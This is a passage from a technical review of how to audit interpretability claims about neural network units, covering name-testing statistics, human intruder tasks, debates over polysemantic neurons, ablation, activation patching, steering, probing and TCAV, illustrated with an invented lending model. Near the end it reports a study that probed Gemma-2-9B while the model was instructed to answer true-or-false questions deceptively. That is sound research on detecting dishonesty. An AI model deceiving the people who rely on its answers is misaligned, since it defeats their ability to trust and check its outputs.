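In the lending example, *m* is 338 for the IoU of "income fell AND same employer". If the auditor chose this name from 1,000 candidates and wants 95% confidence, the margin is 0.13, so the true IoU is between about 0.61 and 0.86. For "income fell", which had an IoU of 0.49, the margin is 0.10. The two ranges don't overlap, so the longer name is better for this lender's applicants. If the auditor tests only the winning name on an equally large set of new applications, *N* is 1 and the margin drops to 0.07, which is a good reason to keep some data back.

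Testing for a rare property takes far more data. With 100 people on parental leave among 10,000 applicants and the same 1,000 candidates, the margin for recall is 0.23. The margin for accuracy is only 0.02, but accuracy is misleading for a property this rare. In simulations by Yan and colleagues with a property that one input in a thousand had, AUROC and recall settled much more slowly than precision and IoU.

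They also propose a way to measure whether a name is stable. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a new probe set of the same size from the original one, with replacement, so that some inputs appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Run the naming method on it and write down the name it picks.
3. Repeat this 100 times and count how often each name wins.
4. Starting with the most frequent name, collect names until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

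The result is a short list instead of a single name. The guarantee holds because any name missing from the list won at most five runs, and the right name is very unlikely to win so few if it is clearly the best and the probe set is large. In a trial on ResNet-50, Network Dissection gave fairly stable and concrete names. CLIP-Dissect gave more varied ones, including some that are odd for an image network, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic".

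These guarantees depend on conditions that an auditor can't take for granted. The right name must be among the candidates, and it must beat all the others by a definite amount. If it isn't among them, the method can pick the same wrong name in all 100 runs. The probe set must be a random sample of the inputs that matter, so a guarantee from one hospital's X-rays doesn't extend to another's. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all reuse the same original inputs.

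### A protocol for accepting a name

In their survey of 138 SAE studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, grade the evidence for a feature's description. A label that rests only on selected activating examples has weak support. Support is moderate if the description predicts activity on unseen inputs of both kinds, and stronger if it also survives hard negatives and distinguishes the feature from similar ones. With the other findings above, this suggests a procedure that an auditor could follow:

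1. Write the name so that two people would agree on the borderline cases, and fix the activation threshold before looking at any test data.
2. Test on inputs that played no part in the naming. Include a random sample in natural proportions, some hard negatives, and data from a second source such as another lender or hospital.
3. Measure precision and recall separately on the random sample and report the counts behind them. If the strength of the activation matters, add the correlation over evenly sampled inputs.
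4. Measure recall for each main kind of case that the name covers, and look for similar units that fire on the exceptions.
5. Score some rival names, a shuffled name, and a simple rule that never reads the name. The real name should beat them all on the same inputs.
6. Repeat the test on several random samples and report how much the scores vary.
7. State where the name holds. "Income fell and same employer, for this lender's 2025 mortgage applicants, at activations above 0.5" is a claim that somebody else can check.

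How high the scores need to be depends on how the auditor will use the name. A precision of 0.8 may be enough for deciding which units to examine next. It would be too low for telling applicants why a bank refused them a loan, because the explanation would be false for one in five of the people whose applications activated the unit.

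## When no name fits: telling a coherent unit from an incoherent one

For the unit in the invented lending model, the search returned the name "income fell AND same employer". That name fits 250 of the 288 applicants who activate the unit, but it doesn't explain why the other 38 do. If a fresh set of applications gives the same result, the auditor has to work out what went wrong.

The name may leave out something that is easy to describe. Perhaps the 38 all moved to another company in the same group, and adding "or same parent company" would fix the name. Or there may be no word for what the applicants share. Perhaps the spending of all 288 shifted gradually in a way that an experienced loan officer would recognise at once. Or the unit may be incoherent, because the 38 have nothing in common with the 250 or with each other.

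A test of the name gives a poor score in all of these cases. To tell them apart, the auditor can show people some applications that activate the unit and some that don't, without giving the name, and see whether they can sort new ones.

| People who see only examples | People who get only the name | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Sort new cases well | Do badly until someone rewrites the name | The namer |
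| Sort new cases well | Do badly however anyone words it | The vocabulary |
| Do badly | Do badly | The unit, or the pattern is one these people can't see |

Giving the task to a machine doesn't settle the last row. The unit's activation is computed from the input, so a second network with enough examples could learn to predict it, even if the unit fired on an arbitrary list of applicants. For an auditor, a unit is coherent if a person can learn its pattern from a few examples and apply it to new cases, which depends partly on the person.

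### Choosing between two pictures

Vision researchers have run tests of this kind since 2021, when Borowski and colleagues devised a two-choice task for the neurons of Inception v1. The participant sees one set of nine pictures that strongly activate a unit and another set of nine that barely activate it, then picks which of two more pictures also strongly activates it. Guessing gives the right answer half the time.

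Borowski and colleagues used the task to compare real photographs with synthetic images made to activate a neuron as much as possible. People did better with the photographs. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues ran the task on more networks and found that larger ones were no easier to interpret. For ResNet-50, people were right about 83% of the time.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, used the same task to test whether neurons or directions make better units. They started with 80 neurons in ResNet-50 and 80 in VGG16, another image network. For each neuron, they took the 300 pictures that activated it most and ran a dictionary method on the layer's activations for those pictures. Like an SAE, the method rewrites the activations as sums of a few directions, here ten. From each set of ten, they kept the direction that was most often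 the strongest, so nearly every neuron had a direction to compare it with. They recruited 481 people online, each of whom saw either neurons or directions.

| Experiment | Neurons | Dictionary directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, left-hand pictures from matching categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, left-hand pictures from matching categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

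The team added the matching categories because they noticed that people could solve some trials without seeing the pattern. If the left-hand pictures all show monkeys and one of the middle pictures does too, the participant can pick the other one. In the later experiments, the left-hand pictures therefore came from the same categories as the right-hand ones, or from the nearest broader category. For ResNet-50, the gap between neurons and directions grew from 4.7 points to 8.9. Colin and colleagues think the fix only partly worked.

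These percentages are easier to read after a correction for guessing. If a participant either sees the pattern or guesses, then

share of trials in which the participant sees the pattern = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

With the matching categories, people saw the pattern in about 52% of trials for ResNet-50's neurons and 70% for the directions. The directions were easier to follow in deeper layers, but depth made no reliable difference for neurons. The two networks were about equally interpretable when compared by their neurons, but ResNet-50 was more interpretable when they were compared by directions.

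A high score in this task doesn't mean that a unit responds to only one thing. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) lists neurons that Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet-50, including one that responds to lipstick and wild boars and another that responds to hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers. Suppose half of the first neuron's top pictures show lipstick and half show boars. The nine pictures on the right will include both kinds in all but 1 in 256 trials. If the correct answer shows a boar, the participant sees other boars on the right and picks the correct answer. So this neuron would score close to 100%, although it is clearly polysemantic. Colin and colleagues expected mixed pictures to lower accuracy, which is plausible for a neuron with a jumble of patterns but not for one with two clear ones.

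### Finding the intruder

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, developed a similar test for text. For each SAE feature, the procedure goes as follows:

1. Collect passages of 32 tokens that activate the feature, and sort them into ten bands by the strength of the activation.
2. Pick a band at random and draw four passages from it.
3. Add an intruder, a passage that activates other features but not this one.
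4. Mark the activating tokens in the four passages. In the intruder, mark random tokens, about as many as in the others.
5. Ask a person or a language model to find the intruder.

The feature's score is the share of trials in which the judge is right. Someone who guesses will score 20%.

The features came from four layers of SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters, and the human judges were Paulo and Belrose themselves. Their accuracy averaged 65% over 56 features, and 78% for the strongest activations. It was above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. With the same correction for guessing, 65% accuracy means that the judge saw the pattern in about 56% of trials.

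The scores for single features are rough because the human judges saw only 10 to 20 trials for most of them. A feature with a true accuracy of 65% could easily score anywhere between 40% and 90% in 15 trials. People who build SAEs professionally may also be better at this task than most. Still, on a smaller set of 40 features, two human judges' scores correlated at 0.87.

Language models can also do the judging. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the human scores. It scored lower than people on most features, which suggests that it wasn't relying on convoluted patterns that people would miss. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, averaged only 27%, barely better than guessing.

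Paulo and Belrose also tried a method that needs less compute, which uses a small text-comparison model to check whether activating passages are similar. It barely beat chance except on the strongest activations, and its correlation with the human scores was only 0.48. The method compares whole passages, so it can't give much weight to the tokens that the feature fired on.

In a variation on the main test, all five passages activated the feature, but one came from a different band of activation strength. If a feature is a simple on-off signal for one property, passages from different bands should look alike, and judges should do no better than chance. Llama 3.1 70B scored 51%, well above chance, when four passages came from the strongest band and one from the weakest. With the strengths reversed, it scored about 13%, below chance. Perhaps the strong passage looked like the best example of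 the pattern, so the model picked one of the weak ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these features can't be both on-off signals and signals for a single property.

### Understanding a feature without describing it

Paulo and Belrose conclude from their test that a feature can be interpretable even if nobody could state its meaning briefly, contrary to the assumption behind most methods. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell activating examples from others. Everyday experience supports this view. Most people can recognise a friend's handwriting, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out.

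The 65% doesn't show that words are unnecessary, though. A judge shown five passages may well think "these four are all dates" and pick the fifth, having named the feature without writing the name down. Better evidence would be a set of features that people sort correctly but that no written name predicts.

Two people can also pass the test without having the same property in mind. Suppose a feature fires only on "Wednesday", and the intruder is about cooking. One judge thinks the feature is for Wednesdays, another for days of the week, and a third for anything to do with the calendar, yet all three find the intruder. So although the correlation of 0.87 means that two judges found the same features easy, they may have had different ideas of what those features were. A harder intruder, such as a passage about Thursday, would separate the judge who thought of Wednesdays from the other two.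 The matching categories in the picture task serve the same purpose.

A feature with several unrelated meanings can also do quite well. Suppose it responds equally often to recipes and court rulings, and an ideal judge looks for the passage that resembles none of the others.

- One time in eight, the four activating passages are all of one kind, and the intruder stands out.
- Half the time, three are of one kind and one is of the other. That one and the intruder both look out of place, so the judge has to toss a coin.
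- Three times in eight, there are two of each kind. The intruder is the only passage without a partner, and the judge finds it.

The expected score is 1/8 + 1/4 + 3/8, or 75%. With three equally common meanings it is 56%, and with four it is 46%. The average feature in the study scored 65%, and a feature with that score could have a single meaning that is hard to make out, or two or three clear ones. Even a score above 80% doesn't rule out a mixture, because the ideal judge scores 85% when one meaning accounts for nine tenths of the activations and another for the rest.

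The marks may also help judges. In the intruder they fall on random tokens, so a judge might notice that they look arbitrary without knowing what connects the marks in the other four passages. In the stored fuzzing tests that Chen examined, the number of marks revealed the answer. Paulo and Belrose roughly matched the number, but they couldn't make random marks look deliberate.

To test whether a unit has one pattern or two, an auditor could group the activating examples that look alike, show people examples from only one group, and ask whether examples from another group belong with them. If people accept the second group and reject hard negatives, the unit has a single pattern as far as those people are concerned.

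### Concepts that may need a new word

If people can sort the examples but can't find a description that works, the language may lack a word for what they see. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect this to happen often. In their view, people and machines categorize the world differently, and even where a machine's concept resembles a human one, the two will usually differ on close inspection. One of their examples is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players and may reflect a pattern that people had never noticed.

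They propose coining words (neologisms) for such concepts. A good new word has to be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would rarely be used, and "thing" covers too much to be informative. They also think a new word would protect researchers from wishful thinking. In 2017, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron" whose activation correlated with whether a text was positive or negative. Calling the concept "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind researchers that it is probably not quite what people mean by sentiment.

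Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words are useful even if existing words could describe any concept, since people couldn't discuss houses very easily if they had to define a house every time. They also expect systems with superhuman abilities to widen the gap between human and model concepts, since people don't yet know how to do what those systems do. This is their reply to the objection that the gap will close as larger models come to share more human concepts. Their prediction about future systems doesn't show that any particular unit lacks a name today.

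As a proof of concept, they added new words to a language model's vocabulary. A model represents each word by a list of numbers, and they trained only the lists for the new words, using data that recorded which of several responses was preferable. One new word let users control the length of a response, and another made responses more varied. A third stood for responses the model rated highly, and using it in prompts showed the team what those responses were like.

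The words for length and variety teach the model human concepts, but an auditor needs to learn the model's concepts. The word for "good" is closer, but people still have to work out its meaning from the responses, and it doesn't correspond to a particular unit. Hewitt and colleagues recognise that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it. We can already refer to any SAE feature by its index number, but "feature 4117" becomes a useful word only when two people who have learned it apply it to the same new cases.

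Asking the model to name what the unit represents may not help either. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) found that a language model can report only some of its internal representations, and that much more of its processing is automatic. A model could therefore respond reliably to a property that it can't put into words.

### Do messy-looking neurons follow a single pattern?

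A unit can look incoherent only because people are looking for the wrong kind of pattern. Suppose a neuron fires on "bank" in articles about rivers and in articles about money. Sorting the passages by meaning gives two unrelated topics, but the neuron may simply detect the word. According to *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), most of the GPT-2 neurons that standard measures flag as polysemantic are word detectors of this kind. Among neurons that respond to particular words, 67.3% did not distinguish between the word's senses, and only 0.1% responded clearly more to one sense. These are shares of the word detectors, not of the flagged neurons, so they support the paper's claim only indirectly. A probe on the neurons that did not distinguish between senses could identify the word 85% of the time but its sense only 42% of the time, which is close to chance.

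In October 2026, Cammarata made a much more ambitious version of this argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped to start OpenAI's project on naming neurons, argues that the field misread its main evidence for superposition. In Cammarata's view, most neurons that appear polysemantic each grew outwards from a single pattern, through a process called recursive generalization. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" as well, and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would struggle to connect "iy" with "do it yourself".

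Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of Inception v1, the network with the famous neuron for cat faces and car fronts, were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the same size and training data, and reports that 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated concepts. If lack of room forces networks to pack unrelated concepts together, the smaller versions should have mixed more of them.

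Cammarata also withdraws an earlier example. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found that a car detector in Inception v1 seemed to feed into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing "car" in a combination of unrelated neurons so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the later layers reads that combination, and he knows of no other published example.

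A neuron in a language model like Qwen3-32B can be positive or negative, and each sign is called a pole. In the essay, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He presents these figures as preliminary and warns that they depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as "one thing". For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

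That caveat matters a great deal because the number of meanings depends on how researchers count them. Liu and colleagues found an average of about five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and more than two in Qwen3-4B. A researcher could count "Titanic", "voyages" and "steam engines" as three meanings, or as one main meaning with two offshoots, so the two results could both be right about neurons that look much the same.

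The same goes for *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), an earlier paper which reports that SAEs split some of Inception v1's polysemantic neurons into cleaner features. This shows that finer units exist, but a coherent unit can be split too. For example, a dog neuron is still coherent even if someone finds separate directions for poodles and terriers.

A more serious problem is that people are very good at finding connections after the fact. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to the essay, includes a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes. Both words end in "-ado", and Colorado does get tornadoes, but neither link necessarily explains the neuron. To test such links, one could show judges two groups of passages, taken from the same neuron in half the trials and from two different neurons in the other half, and ask whether the groups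 share a neuron. If the judges can't tell, the links are no better than those anyone could invent for a random pair. Watching a neuron grow during training, as Cammarata did, gives better evidence than a link proposed afterwards, but the cases still need to be chosen at random.

Even a correct account of how a neuron developed may be a poor guide to what it does. "Iy" is connected to "diy", and "diy" to "do it yourself", but "iy" and "do it yourself" have nothing in common. An auditor who knows this history still wouldn't know whether the neuron has also come to fire on "home improvement". The auditor would need to list the related terms the neuron might respond to and test each one.

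In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions directly. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks (the experts). They grouped each neuron's activations into roles, based on what caused them and what later neurons did with them, and found that most neurons have either one role or one that matters far more than the rest. AI agents then wrote descriptions, and a judge using these could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The agents could also write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

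These are good results for units that many researchers had given up on. But a comparison with random text rarely reveals that a description is too broad. The descriptions also work best for strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues agree that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the results are based on, and suggests trying gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. An auditor would want results on these inputs too, because people who misuse a model don't stick to ordinary text.

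inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested a different part of the Goodfire argument, the claim that only a small share of neurons matters for any one token. Across 23 models, larger ones needed a smaller share but a greater number. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000, even when the model's predictions could get slightly worse. This makes a complete account of a large model more work, but it doesn't show that any single neuron is incoherent.

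In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai also found that the neurons in an expert looked selective on the tokens the model sent to that expert. The neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead, so much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens beforehand. They haven't repeated this check on the model Goodfire studied, and they have yet to run their direct test of the 90% figure.

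Sometimes the pattern is in what a neuron does rather than in what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the model towards the word "John" in two unrelated settings, one a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. The fault here is in the naming method, which used only the inputs.

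These results suggest that it is unsafe to call a unit incoherent just because its top examples look unrelated. They don't justify assuming that a hidden pattern exists, and the 90% figure in particular needs to be tested by people who don't know which answer would support it.

### A feature that is almost about the letter B

In the cases so far, the human concept is vague, so it is hard to say exactly how far a unit's pattern is from it. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by using spelling. Whether a token starts with "b" is a matter of fact, and the categories nest perfectly, since every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s".

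They took 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and recorded their features' activations on 168,964 tokens. For each letter in each SAE, they took the features that fire on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter and kept the one that fires on the fewest tokens overall. If SAEs learned the alphabet the way people do, this feature would fire on the tokens starting with that letter and no others. It came close in only 5% of SAE-letter pairs.

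Most of the features were too broad. They tended to fire on tokens with the letter in second place, and the one for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", where the letter comes later. Zhang and colleagues found no description that captured the full set of tokens such a feature fires on. Their rule for "b" had an F1 of 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary, so an auditor who tested it only on held-out tokens would have been satisfied with it.

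The vocabulary seems to be the problem here, but the selection method also contributes. It requires one feature to cover 70% of a letter's tokens, so it misses an SAE that represents the letter well with several features. The selection method also complicates the mismatch in nesting. Of 58,104 pairs in which one human category lies inside another, only 0.8% kept that relationship among the features. Tokens starting with "tw", for example, ended up under "w" rather than "t", because the features for both letters cover them and the method picks whichever fires on fewer tokens.

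Where two features were active together, a simple rule described the overlap well in 31% of cases. For example, one feature responded to forms of "add" and another to verbs about sorting, and the rule "add", "insert" or "delete" described their overlap with an F1 of 0.94. Most people have no single word for that group, though a programmer might call them editing operations. The team found no meaning in other overlaps, even where the two features fired together 18 times as often as chance would predict, so frequent overlap does not guarantee that there is a concept to name.

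### Teaching chess champions without a definition

People can teach each other a concept that has no name by showing examples. Schut and colleagues tried this with concepts from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Researchers had already found signs of familiar human concepts, such as king safety, inside chess programs. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that strong human players did not already have but could learn. Their candidates were directions in AlphaZero's activations, which are units in the sense used here.

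They then taught the concepts to four grandmasters who had each won a world championship title. The grandmasters studied positions that illustrated a concept, along with AlphaZero's choices in those positions. Hewitt and colleagues describe the result as a success and the concepts as alien but learnable. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) also count the study as interpretability work with a demonstrated use beyond interpretability.

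The pupils were chosen deliberately. Hewitt and colleagues borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people can learn what lies just beyond their present ability with help. AlphaZero's ideas may be within reach of a world champion, but a beginner who saw the same positions might conclude that the moves were random. So when people fail to learn a unit's pattern from examples, the auditor should try teaching it to experts before concluding that the unit is incoherent.

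However, four players is a small sample, and better play doesn't prove that a player has learned the intended concept. A grandmaster could also improve by imitating AlphaZero's general style or by practicing with difficult positions. To rule out these explanations, a study would include new positions where applying the concept leads to a different move than following AlphaZero's usual style, and would compare the players with others who had studied unrelated positions.

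The auditor of the lending model could run the same kind of test with loan officers. Each officer studies 20 applications that activate the unit and 20 similar ones that don't, then works alone to mark which of 100 new applications, including hard negatives, should activate it. A control group does the same with 20 applications that the auditor picked at random and called active. Because people can see patterns even in random examples, this group shows how much agreement to expect when there is nothing to learn. If the first group's marks match the unit's activity, and the officers also agree with one another on the borderline applications, they have learned a real pattern, and the auditor can then ask them to try to describe it.

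## Checking whether the model uses what the unit detects

An auditor may have found a unit that detects parental leave and confirmed its name, but the model could still ignore it. Take a stripped-down lending model with two units, A and B. Both are 1 for every applicant on parental leave and 0 for everyone else, so both have a precision and recall of 1, and "on parental leave" is the right name for both. The model then computes

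credit score = 650 − 30 × A + 0 × B

Being on leave lowers an applicant's score by 30 points, entirely through A. Setting A to zero for someone on leave raises the score from 620 to 650, while setting B to zero doesn't change it.

Real networks can have units like B, for example because the form makes leave so easy to detect that many units track it, or because the unit feeds a different output, such as a forecast of who will want a savings account. Ji and colleagues warn that naming redundant neurons can mislead people about what drives a network's decisions. A unit like B would still pass their test on generated pictures, which measures only activation.

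Recording more applicants wouldn't help either. Since A and B are always equal, "650 − 30 × B" fits every applicant as well as the true formula does. To find out which unit the model uses, the auditor has to change one and leave the other alone.

### Ablation, swapping and steering

Ablation removes a unit's contribution, either by setting the unit to zero (zero ablation) or by setting it to its average over the probe set (mean ablation). Zero is a natural choice for an SAE feature, which is zero on most inputs. But a neuron that usually sits near 5 may never be zero, and setting it to zero may make the later layers behave unusually. The average can also be a value the unit never takes. For example, a unit that is 0 for half the applicants and 10 for the rest has an average of 5.

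Swapping, which researchers usually call activation patching, runs the model on one input but gives the unit the value it had on another:

effect = (output for applicant 2 with applicant 1's value) − (ordinary output for applicant 2)

Copying A's value from someone on leave to someone at work lowers the second person's score by 30 points. The result can depend on which inputs the auditor pairs. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, add that measuring the effect in probabilities instead of logits (the raw scores from which probabilities are computed) can change which components look most important. It is therefore best to choose the measure in advance and try several kinds of pair.

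Steering adds a multiple of the unit's direction *d* to the layer's activations *h*, giving *h* + *s* × *d*. The auditor can choose any strength *s*, including a negative one, and can steer on inputs where the unit is normally inactive.

An auditor who edits SAE features needs one more precaution. If the auditor replaces a layer's activations with an edited reconstruction, the output may change because of what the reconstruction leaves out, not because of the edit. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to keep the original activations and add only the difference the edit makes to the reconstruction.

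| Intervention | If the output changes | If it doesn't change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | The output depends on the unit's value, unless zero is abnormal for this unit | The model doesn't need the unit on these inputs, though another unit may be standing in for it |
| Mean ablation | The output depends on how far the unit is from its average | As above, or the unit was already close to its average |
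| Swapping | This unit's difference between the two inputs is enough to change the output | The difference isn't enough by itself, though it might be in combination with other units |
| Steering | Pushing the activations this way can change the output, though the model may never do so itself | The unit has little influence at this strength on these inputs |

The second column of the table assumes that the edited activations resemble ones the model normally has. Makelov and colleagues (2024), whose work Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, showed how a swap can mislead when this assumption fails. Suppose the lending model has a third unit, C, which is zero for every real applicant but would lower the score by 60 points if it were ever 1. An auditor takes the direction that combines B and C in equal parts and copies the value along it from an applicant on leave to one at work. This sets both units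 to 0.5, and the score falls by 30 points. The whole drop comes from C, which was inactive until the swap, because B has no effect on the score. The auditor could wrongly conclude that the swap shows how leave affects the score.

The third column has a different weakness. If the lending model subtracted 30 × max(A, B) and both units were 1, ablating either one alone would change nothing, because the other would still be 1. Ablating both would raise the score by 30 points. So a negative result for one unit doesn't show that the model ignores leave. The auditor should also ablate all the known detectors of leave together, and compare applications that differ only in the answers that reveal leave.

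To test a positive result, the auditor can compare it with the effect of random edits of the same size, use replacement values taken from real applicants, and check whether the intervention also changes outputs that should stay the same.

### Properties that a probe finds but the model may not need

To test how often BERT contains information it doesn't use, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties from its activations. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until a probe was at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered activations of its last layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. With nothing removed, BERT predicted 94%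 of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Parts of speech, 45 kinds | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Parts of speech, 12 kinds | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
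| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find the start and end of phrases fairly well, yet removing that information did not harm the model. Removing part-of-speech information did. The first row is harder to interpret because BERT's layers have only 768 directions, so removing any 738 of them badly damages the model. In the control, removing the same number of random directions caused most of the damage seen in that row. Elazar and colleagues also caution against using such results to rank properties by importance.

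In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. With that word hidden, accuracy was 57.7% before anything was removed. Removing information about where phrases end lowered it by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions, so BERT may use phrase boundaries a little when the task is harder. An average can also hide large differences between cases. With the word hidden, removing information about the 12 parts of speech cut accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. An auditor should therefore look at the effect on each group of applicants.

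The method removes only what a linear probe can find. When the team removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of it, losing only about 6 to 13 points. The later layers had presumably rebuilt it from traces that a linear probe couldn't use.

Activations can also affect a model's answer even when a probe reads the concept from them poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image transformers that count objects. In the last layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the activations for the parts of the image containing the objects, but swapping those activations had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, yet swapping activations could change the answer. An auditor who intervened only on the best detectors would have missed the middle-layer activations that affected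 the answer.

Even a probe whose direction does affect the output may rely partly on features that don't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied a probe for whether statements are true to Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They ranked SAE features by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe, and separately by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in the feature. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Ablating features that were high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they ablated. Ablating features that were high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. The probe-only features had a much larger effect on the probe's own reading.

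The contrast shrank to 12% against 9% when the team chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. Part of the contrast comes from ranking features by direction alone, since ablating a barely active feature can't have much effect. When the team also took activity into account, a set of features chosen from the probe flipped 17.6%. The flips didn't make the model more honest, since 86 of the 90 flips in one test were from "True" to "False", whatever the right answer was.

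*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found a sharper split in the smaller model Llama-3.2-1B. Ablating the features that contributed only to a probe never changed the model's top prediction, while ablating those that contributed only to the output always did. The output-only sets were usually larger, about twice the size on average.

### TCAV: how sensitive is a decision to a concept?

Ablating units one at a time takes many runs. A cheaper approach is to calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, turned this into a test called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). To find out whether stripes matter to an image network's "zebra" output, it proceeds as follows:

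1. Collect pictures of striped things and some random pictures, and record a layer's activations on both.
2. Train a linear probe to tell the two sets apart. The concept vector *v* is the direction at right angles to the probe's boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures, with length 1.
3. For each picture *x* of a zebra, compute the directional derivative, which is the rate at which the zebra output *g* rises as the activations *h* move along *v*:

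   *S*(*x*) = limit, as ε shrinks to 0, of [*g*(*h* + ε*v*) − *g*(*h*)] ÷ ε = ∇*g*(*h*) · *v*

   Here ∇*g*(*h*), the gradient, lists how fast the output changes with each activation.
4. Compute the share of zebra pictures for which the derivative is positive:

   TCAV score = (zebra pictures with *S*(*x*) > 0) ÷ (all zebra pictures)

5. Repeat everything with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5.

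The last step is necessary because even a probe trained on two random sets of pictures produces a vector that can be scored. Such vectors should have no consistent effect, so their scores should average about 0.5. In one layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but this test ruled it out. A more direct safeguard is to compare the concept's scores with those of many random vectors.

To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them. In some training sets the captions were often wrong. The team then tested each network on pictures without captions, and a drop in accuracy showed that it had been relying on them. TCAV scores closely matched these results for cabs and cucumbers. The team also showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to the output, and asked how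 important the picture and the caption were to the network. Their answers were right only 52% of the time, where chance was 50%.

They also applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the signs that doctors look for had high scores. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm typical of grade 2 also scored highly, which fitted the model's tendency to grade mild cases (grade 1) as moderate (grade 2). The doctor they consulted wanted the model to give that sign less weight for grade 1. This is a good use of TCAV because it connected a known error to something a specialist could correct.

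The TCAV score counts only the sign of the derivative, so an influence of 0.001 counts as much as one of 30. In the lending example, the derivative of the credit score is −30 for A and 0 for B. Neither is positive, so both units get a TCAV score of 0, although only A affects the credit score. An auditor should report the size of the derivatives as well, and count zeros separately from negatives. Like any probe direction, the concept vector may also reflect things that happen to appear with stripes in the pictures.

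### Which scores predict the effect of an intervention

Auditors need a way to choose which of a model's thousands of units to intervene on. The usual scores measure how closely a unit's activity correlates with the output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested whether such scores predict the effect of changing the unit. They used SAE features from four language models (GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama 3.1 8B) and eleven tasks, including naming a country's capital, finding antonyms and simple addition. They chose candidate features on 7,063 prompts and held out 1,755 others for evaluation.

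The alternative they tested is a gradient prediction, which they call attribution:

predicted effect = average over prompts of (change to the activations) · (gradient of the output)

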